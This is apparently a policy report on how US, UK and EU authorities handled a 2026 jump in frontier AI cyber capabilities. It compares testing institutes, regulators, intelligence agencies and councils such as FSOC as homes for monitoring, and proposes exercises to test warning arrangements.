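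In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive. Anthropic said the directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for people who were not US nationals, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. AISI was running Mythos 5 by late July, so the suspension had either ended or exempted some foreign bodies. The directive still showed European agencies that an agreement with a developer might not guarantee access. It also showed that the US government could restrict a model through export law, although the executive order had set up only a voluntary scheme.

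ENISA was testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, five months after the announcement. Techzine reported that Anthropic had a newer version by then, 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which safeguards the agency's copy had. This makes it difficult to compare ENISA's access with AISI's.

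The delay may have done little practical damage. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Despina Spanou of the Commission said Europe should not neglect basic security while it looked at new models. European users could also install the fixes that Glasswing partners produced. But Europe's agencies had to judge the risk without testing the model themselves, relying on what the company selling it or a British institute said.

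### Why finance moved first

Banks were not obviously in greater danger than anyone else. Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's examples specifically concerned a financial institution, although one browser attack could have let a hostile website read data from a victim's bank. Hospitals and town halls use the same browsers and operating systems as banks.

Finance had a better way of passing on the warning. Most of the American bank heads were already in Washington for a meeting of their trade body, and British bank heads had a resilience group with its own AI taskforce, so nobody had to decide whom to invite or explain why they should come. There were also fewer people to reach, since a few chief executives run most of the large banks, whereas tens of thousands of local systems supply America's water.

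Supervisors could also expect the banks to listen. Regulators make banks hold capital against operational risks, including cyberattacks, and the Federal Reserve has examiners who know how each large bank works. If a bank ignored the warning, its examiner could raise it again. Bailey said in his April speech that cyber had risen up regulators' list of risks "faster than any other category in recent years", so the warning fitted work they were already doing.

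It was also obvious in each country who should call the meeting. The Treasury secretary called it in the United States and the Bank of England called it in Britain, where the NCSC supplied the technical knowledge. CISA would have been the natural agency to convene many other American industries, but it could not yet use the model.

The little evidence there is about those other industries suggests that they became involved later. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, healthcare and communications had not been well represented among its first partners. More organizations from those industries joined on day 56. Platformer noted that, on the day of the announcement, news broke that Iran had hacked American water and energy utilities. The people who run those utilities seem to have had no equivalent of the bankers' meeting.

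Local governments did get some information. On 28 April, California's emergency services office circulated a bulletin, Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), marked as free for anyone to share. It explained what the model was and why Anthropic restricted it, but took part of its account of the danger from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner. A council's IT manager was therefore reading some of Anthropic's claims third-hand. The bulletin was still useful, because the manager mainly needed to know that installing updates had become more urgent.

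Small firms had little more than general advice. In Britain they could read AISI's report or join Cyber Essentials, and the government's letter went to business leaders. In the United States, the June order directed CISA to help small operators too, but left unclear how the agency would pay for this. Two months after the bank heads met, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that infrastructure companies monitor forthcoming guidance from CISA.

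### What the delay cost

Time horizons give a rough measure of how far capabilities moved while governments prepared their responses. If the best models' horizon doubles every 4.7 months (about 143 days), as AISI estimates, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/143) in d days. The last column of the table uses AISI's older estimate of eight months for comparison.

| Response | Days after 7 April | Growth at 4.7 months | Growth at 8 months |
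|---|---|---|---|
| UK joint statement | 38 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| US executive order | 56 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| US testing framework | 118 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| ENISA testing a Mythos model | 156 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |

If the best model had an eight-hour horizon on 7 April, for instance, the faster trend would give about 14 hours by 3 August, which is longer than the longest task in the suite AISI was using. A threshold set to fit April's models would have been badly out of date by the time the framework was ready.

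These figures hold only if progress is smooth and the February trend continued. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, so growth could have been faster, or progress could have slowed for a while after a jump. The calculation also measures skill at hacking tasks rather than damage, so a horizon 1.8 times as long does not mean 1.8 times as many successful attacks, especially if defenders have spent the same months fixing flaws.

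American officials had known about the model since about 10 March. Counting from then, the order took 84 days and the framework 146, and the horizon would have doubled by the time the framework was ready. For the British advice, it is fairer to stop counting at the open letter, which gave firms much of the practical message that the May statement repeated. The letter came on day 8 of the original count, when expected growth was only about 4%.

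Another way to judge the delay is by when attackers could get similar capabilities. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open models might match the leading ones at finding bugs in about six months, or around early October. AISI's later estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap would put the earliest date at 7 August, four days after the framework. On that estimate, nearly all of the shortest likely warning time had passed when the framework came out, compared with about a week when the British letter did. Publishing the framework sooner would not have stopped an open model, but earlier access for trusted partners could have given them longer to fix their systems.

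### Quick work, or a helpful developer

Defenders of informal co-ordination can point out that much happened without a plan. Officials met the banks on the first day, AISI published within six days, and within weeks software makers were fixing flaws that had survived for decades. Nobody had to pass a law or settle which agency was in charge. Under a formal process, officials might have spent those weeks deciding whether the model met a definition.

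This response depended on Anthropic's decision to warn officials, withhold the model and give AISI a copy to test. If the company had put Mythos Preview on sale instead, attackers and defenders would have got access to it on the same day, and governments might have learned about the jump in capabilities from a cyberattack. Caroli asked what would have happened if the developer had been the Chinese company DeepSeek. Europe's experience is a partial answer, because most European agencies received very little from Anthropic even though it was being open with Washington and London.

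Anthropic's warning was also about hacking. Most governments already have an agency for that, banks already have rules for it, and software flaws can be fixed. A warning that a model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus would have been harder to act on, because hospitals would have had no update to install and the Treasury would have had no reason to call anyone.

The second account explains more of what happened. Informal co-ordination was fast where officials had both the information and an existing group to give it to, and slow or absent elsewhere. Governments can create such groups for water and healthcare before the next warning, but it is less certain that they can count on receiving one. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September, much faster than it got a Mythos model, but by then the EU's enforcement powers were in force and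 OpenAI had been offering access since May. It is hard to tell which of these led to the faster access.

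## Comparing the bodies that could do the job

In 2026 testing institutes, intelligence agencies, finance ministries and regulators each did part of the work of dealing with a capability jump, and none did all of it. A government looking for a permanent home for the work has six main options. They differ in seven ways:

- breadth, meaning how many kinds of capability the body watches, including ones that nobody has listed
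- access to models before their release
- the technical skill to test a model and interpret the result
- speed, from the first sign to a warning
- the power to assign an owner
- independence from both developers and ministers
- openness, so that outsiders can check its record.

Some of the qualities that would help a body do this job conflict. Developers show more to a body that keeps their secrets, but outsiders then find it harder to judge that body's work. A unit close to the prime minister can make a department take on a problem, but the prime minister can also tell the unit to keep quiet.

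| Design | Breadth | Access | Skill | Speed | Assigning | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Intelligence agency | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Unit at the centre of government | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Lead sector regulator | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |
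| Regulator for general-purpose models | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Outside or international panel | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |

These ratings are rough judgements, based mostly on how existing bodies have performed. Adding them up would be misleading, because a body that never sees a model can't make up for that by being open. No design rates above fair on access, since institutes and intelligence agencies need the developer's consent and the EU's legal powers may not fully apply until release. The only design that is good at assigning owners is poor at testing models, so a government will probably need at least two bodies.

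### Testers and intelligence agencies

Pistillo and Stix want developers to report precursor capabilities to a testing institute. The case for this is that an institute's staff often see a result first and understand it best. AISI's record in 2026 supports this, at least for cyber-offence. The usual objection is that an institute can't make anyone act on what it finds. Its defenders can reply that it would be enough for other agencies to have a duty to answer the institute, and that a government could create this duty without turning the institute into a regulator.

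The Trump administration chose an intelligence agency, the NSA, to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Such an agency can compare what a model does with what hostile states and criminals are trying to do, and it already has secure buildings and skilled hackers. Besides the NSA's double role as attacker and defender, the main objection is secrecy. Britain's NCSC partly answers that objection, since it belongs to GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, yet publishes forecasts and advises small businesses.

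That solution would not work for every capability. Few voters would want an intelligence agency to study how chatbots change their political opinions, even if its staff had no intention of interfering. A different body therefore needs to monitor persuasion, regardless of which one monitors hacking.

### The case for sector regulators

Britain's financial authorities have recently had to defend the sector-based approach in detail. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Critical third parties are suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once,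 and designation puts some of their services under financial supervision.

All three authorities rejected the criticism, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury pointed out that existing rules require firms to manage technology risks, including those from AI.

The Bank gave the fullest reply. Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, explained in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank had been watching four kinds of AI risk since April 2025. Three came from the financial sector's own use of AI: its role in the main decisions of banks and insurers, its role in market trading, and firms' dependence on AI suppliers. The fourth was the changing cyber threat from outside. The Bank was also working with AISI on the risks of AI agents, and the industry's resilience group had published two severe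 but plausible scenarios in which attackers used new AI technology.

Breeden's letter is dated 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Bank had identified the right danger a year early and already had a group that could meet about it, which is better than most sectors managed. In Washington, warnings about the systems that move money between banks similarly helped to get the Treasury secretary interested in AI, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). A regulator who talks regularly to the firms it oversees will hear what they are afraid of.

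But the FCA acknowledged in its reply that AI's effect on Britain's cyber resilience needs a system-wide response, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). A financial regulator can take part in that response but can't run it for hospitals or water companies.

The Treasury did start designating suppliers, and oversight of the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle began on 13 July. Five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, followed on 17 November. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that oversight covers only specific services to the financial sector. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. The EU had designated 19 technology suppliers under its equivalent law by the first British round, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*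 (2026).

Adding the AI companies to the scheme would help protect banks if a model they depend on stopped working. It would do little about a jump in capabilities, because the scheme deals with disruption to a supplier's services, and a criminal can attack a bank with a model the bank has never bought.

A sector regulator may also decide not to look for new AI capabilities. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that American banking agencies spent much of 2026 placing agentic AI (systems that act on their own) outside their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. A supervisor with no rules on agentic AI has less reason to ask banks about it, though there may be good reasons to keep a fast-changing technology out of old guidance.

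A government can extend a sector regulator's remit when it finds a gap. British ministers have announced that they will bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act, a move the FCA welcomed. This should help Ofcom deal with illegal or harmful content, but a chatbot that is very good at political argument might still fall outside the Act. Closing each gap also takes a legislative process, and somebody has to find the gap first. Sector regulators are therefore much better suited to overseeing a capability once it has been identified than to noticing it.

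### A regulator for models, or outside experts

The EU has chosen a regulator for general-purpose models, and Parliament's human rights committee and some members of Congress want something similar. The advantage of such a regulator is that a developer answers to the same office whatever capabilities its model gains.

Apart from the AI Office's staff shortage, the main problem is that a regulator would find it embarrassing to announce that a model it had recently approved was dangerous. American aviation has a good solution. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not answer to it, investigates accidents and can criticise its decisions. A government that creates an AI regulator could keep its testing institute separate for the same reason.

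Outside experts are the most independent option. The UN and the EU both have scientific panels. Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed an independent coordinator as a fallback if the US government could not create its own clearing house. They suggested housing the coordinator at an organisation such as MITRE or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

An outside body has trouble getting secret information, and nobody has to follow its advice. An independent coordinator could get more information by signing agreements with developers, as testing institutes do. An international panel would find it harder to get information, because governments are unlikely to tell rivals which attacks they can't stop. Its members would be more useful for judging how well national bodies perform, since their own reputations aren't at stake.

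### A unit at the centre of government

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, argued for a central AI risks council where technical leaders from the main American developers would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and Chinese models, and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation.

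Each meeting would produce a secret assessment of the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in that evidence and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would receive the assessment and be accountable for what happened next. That official could order more government testing, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this would not need a new agency or law. At CISA she set up a similar forum for sharing information about cyber threats. She found that fierce competitors would co-operate when the government brought them together, but she says the forum lacked "cadence and consequence".

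The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced six weeks later, has the seniority she wanted. But it began with a 120-day programme of work, which would allow 17 assessments at one per weekly meeting.

The proposal's weakness is its lack of independence. Developers would help write the assessments of their own models, and a White House official might not want to hear bad news about an industry the president supports. Easterly could answer that the intelligence officials taking part can challenge the companies, and that a named official is at least easy to blame afterwards. But Congress would struggle to blame anyone if it never saw the secret assessments. A yearly count of the warnings and the decisions made on them would help Congress judge who was responsible.

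### What happened to the councils created after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis spread partly through companies that no single regulator fully understood, such as the insurer AIG. In response, the United States and the EU both created councils to look for risks that individual regulators could miss. Their record is the best available evidence of how a co-ordinating body behaves after the crisis that led to its creation.

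In the United States, the Treasury secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which consists mainly of financial regulators. Its legal purposes include finding threats to financial stability that arise outside finance, so a model that can break into banks is within its remit. According to the Federal Register (2026), it can collect information from regulators, identify gaps and publicly recommend stricter rules, though the agencies can ignore the recommendations. Its strongest power is to put a company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. This requires the support of two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, or seven out of ten when every seat is full.

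In 2013 and 2014, FSOC used that power on four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. None of them is still designated (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

In March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled MetLife's designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council* because the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider the cost. According to Courthouse News, she also criticised the council for never analysing whether MetLife's troubles would seriously damage the financial system, writing that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

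Jack Lew, then Treasury secretary, replied that the failures of AIG and Lehman Brothers had also looked very unlikely beforehand. He said that if the council waited until threats were likely, "we will pave the way for the next crisis", according to American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council*. The government appealed but dropped the case under President Trump. The council has not designated a company for more than a decade, the same newspaper noted in *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

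Lew was right about rare disasters, but Collyer's point would matter for AI too. A body that restricted a developer because of a frightening test score could expect a judge to ask how the capability being tested leads to harm and what the restriction costs. Uplift studies help answer the first question, but they can take months. A body that only tells another agency to look into a problem would be much harder to sue, because it imposes nothing on the developer.

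FSOC has had some success with recommendations. The Securities and Exchange Commission had failed to agree on new rules for money market funds, where many people and companies keep spare cash. In November 2012 FSOC proposed recommendations, and the commission adopted reforms 20 months later. FSOC's pressure probably helped, but the reforms were not enough, and the Federal Reserve had to rescue the funds in March 2020.

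Attention faded as the crisis receded. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who oversee the financial agencies, found that the committee on designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024. It missed about 18 of the quarterly meetings its charter required. FSOC explained that nobody had selected a company for designation. Two other committees were meeting regularly to monitor risks, and the inspectors found no failure to meet the law's requirements. They suggested changing the charter so that the committee meets only when it has a case. That is sensible for a committee that reviews cases, but a body that is supposed to find new dangers has to look for them without waiting for a referral.

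The chair's politics also affected what the council counted as a danger. In 2023, under President Biden, the threshold was anything that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy. The version proposed in March 2026 requires severe damage to the broader economy, and it treats burdensome regulation as a possible risk to stability. There are reasonable arguments for each change. The thresholds of a unit run from the White House would probably shift in the same way.

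FSOC watched AI mostly as an investment and a useful tool. On 25 March 2026, 13 days before the Mythos announcement, its members discussed AI investment, geopolitical risks and private credit, according to the US Treasury (2026). Its AI working group was meant to find good uses for AI in agencies and encourage responsible adoption, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*. Public summaries of its meetings are short and may leave out secret discussions. Still, when Bessent wanted to warn the banks in April, he and Powell called their chief executives directly.

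An AI body should copy one idea from the March proposal. FSOC would notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask for a written reply by a set date. The agency would have to explain what it planned to do, what effect it expected and how long the work would take. FSOC still could not force the agency to act, but it would know whether the agency had decided anything. The guidance was not yet final when the inspectors reported at the end of July.

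Such a body need not be expensive. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) puts FSOC's fiscal 2027 budget at $9.3 million, close to the $8 million that Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated for their clearing house. Both figures are low partly because other agencies would do most of the work.

The EU's version, the European Systemic Risk Board, can't give orders, but it already requires recipients of its recommendations to either act or explain why not. The president of the European Central Bank chairs the board, and national central bank governors hold most of the votes.

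The board's record suggests that a duty to reply is useful but changes policy slowly. In November 2016 the board warned eight countries about weaknesses in their housing markets. In September 2019 it sent formal recommendations to six of them because it thought they had not done enough, though several had taken some action. In January 2022 it published a recommendation that European financial supervisors create a framework for co-ordinating their response to a major cyber incident. Two and a half years later, they announced that they would set one up. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber time horizons would grow more than 80-fold in that time.

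The comparison with AI has serious limits:

- Banks must give their supervisors a great deal of data, whereas most AI testing outside the EU depends on consent.
- Debts and house prices usually build up over years, so a council that meets quarterly has several chances to notice a problem. One new model can change the position between meetings.
- Nearly all the members of the financial councils regulate finance, and they share a vocabulary and a purpose. A council for AI capabilities would have to bring together people who work on viruses, elections and power stations.
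- A central bank can lend money to stop a panic after a warning has failed. There is no equivalent for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Most of these differences make the job of monitoring AI harder, but one makes it easier. Testers can rerun the same model in a controlled setting, which is impossible with a financial crisis.

### Testing an arrangement before it is needed

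A government can test its arrangements by making up a capability that no regulator clearly covers and seeing how officials handle it. Suppose a new model can invent a complete life for a person who doesn't exist, with school reports, medical letters, tenancy agreements and ten years of consistent social media posts. In Britain the Home Office issues passports, the FCA supervises banks, the health service keeps medical records and councils register voters. The ICO protects information about real people, so an invented person might be outside its remit.

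A small team that is not taking part in the exercise would write a realistic test report and send it through the normal channels among routine results. The team should also include decoys, such as a high score on a test where most models already score near the maximum. Participants would know that an exercise was happening that month, but not which reports belonged to it. They would also need a phone number to call to check whether a report was fictional before warning the public.

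The organisers would then measure four things:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the arrival of the report until someone records it as a possible jump |
| Time to assign | From that record until a named body accepts responsibility in writing |
| False alarms | The share of decoys that officials refer to another agency as real dangers |
| Unanswered referrals | The share of referrals with no decision by the reply date |

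The measures work only in combination. If the organisers plant four real findings and six decoys, a unit that refers all ten on the first day will have an excellent time to notice but a false alarm rate of 100%. A unit that assigns everything to the Home Office will also be quick at first, but will lose that advantage when the Home Office fails to answer.

A single success is weak evidence that an arrangement works. One that loses one finding in five still has about an even chance of handling three in a row correctly (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), and its chance of an unbroken run falls below 5% only at 14 findings. Planting several small findings each quarter would therefore reveal more than a dramatic exercise every two years, and it would take less of ministers' time.

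No government appears to have published timings from an exercise of this kind, but some have held related ones. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. It ran another that September. Both exercises dealt with security incidents involving AI systems rather than a capability jump, and the main published result was a playbook on sharing information, released in January 2025.

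At its July meeting, FSOC heard about an exercise on geopolitical risk, but the US Treasury's announcement, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026), gave no results. The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests of the financial system. Those tests could show whether banks can withstand an attack, but it would be obvious from the start which body was responsible for dealing with it.

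Pandemic exercises have produced more candid results. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, in which federal agencies and a dozen states responded to an invented flu that began in China. Participants were unclear about which federal agency was responsible for what, and Covid-19 arrived within months. Britain's 2016 flu exercise, Cygnus, concluded that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic. The government had not fully carried out most of its recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. The organisers of an AI exercise should therefore publish what went wrong, name an official to fix each fault, and check the fixes in the next exercise.
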